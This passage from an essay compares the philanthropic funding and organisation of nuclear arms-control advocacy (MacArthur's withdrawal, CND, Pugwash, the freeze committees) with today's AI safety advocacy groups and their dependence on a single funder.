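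John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation soon appealed to its individual supporters. In *‘A big blow’*, Tierney (2021) wrote of "considerable urgency" and recalled more than two decades of support from MacArthur. The center is the research partner of the Council for a Livable World, and their legal forms mattered when MacArthur left. The council asks individuals to support candidates, which a private foundation may not do, so this part of the work was less exposed to MacArthur's decision.

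The eventual gap was smaller than MacArthur's earlier budget might suggest. Toma (2022) estimated it at about $5 million a year after 2023, once new funders such as Longview Philanthropy were included. MacArthur's final grants came to $10 million a year, so other funders would have replaced about half the money. Toma still thought the field was badly neglected and argued that replacing MacArthur's grants would not be enough, because small, restricted grants give groups less freedom than large, multi-year commitments.

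Grantees confirmed some of these fears in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, published in early 2024. They described nuclear security as the hardest hit of the fields that MacArthur was leaving, because it had so few other funders. They also thanked the foundation for its support and its help in finding new money. Their complaints are more informative than their thanks, because grantees who may want another grant have a reason to be polite.

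MacArthur's exit was gentler than the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, since groups had almost three years to prepare and could keep the money they had already spent. It shows that a funder can shrink a whole field without disagreeing with anyone in it. CND was much less exposed to MacArthur's decision because its money comes from members and legacies.

### Comparison with AI safety advocacy

AI safety has close equivalents of most of these groups. Its early research circle resembled Pugwash, but Pugwash could reach officials on both sides of the Cold War, while AI safety's experts have had better access in Washington and London than in Beijing. Committees such as Public First do roughly what Szilard's council did, with far more money. PauseAI's chapters have much of the freedom to campaign that the freeze committees had. However, representatives of the freeze committees set national strategy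 at a conference, while PauseAI's three executives set it in consultation with the chapters.

No AI safety group yet has a voting membership like CND's. CND's history suggests that a group could add one later, but CND already had thousands of active supporters when it admitted them as members. AI safety depends more on one funder than the nuclear field did. Coefficient Giving provided 74% of the money from AI safety's main funders in 2025, while MacArthur provided 45% of nuclear philanthropy. If Coefficient stopped funding the field, Anthropic's newly rich employees might replace some of the money, a source that the nuclear groups never had.

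States built nuclear weapons, while companies are building the most advanced AI. The physicists who worked on the bomb earned salaries, and the project continued after Joseph Rotblat, later one of Pugwash's leaders, left it in 1944. AI researchers are harder to replace, and some own valuable shares. They can pressure their employer, as OpenAI's staff did over Greg Brockman's donations, and fund campaigns to regulate it. But their shares may lose value if those campaigns succeed, whereas the academics who sent 2% of their income to Szilard's candidates had no financial stake in the arms race.
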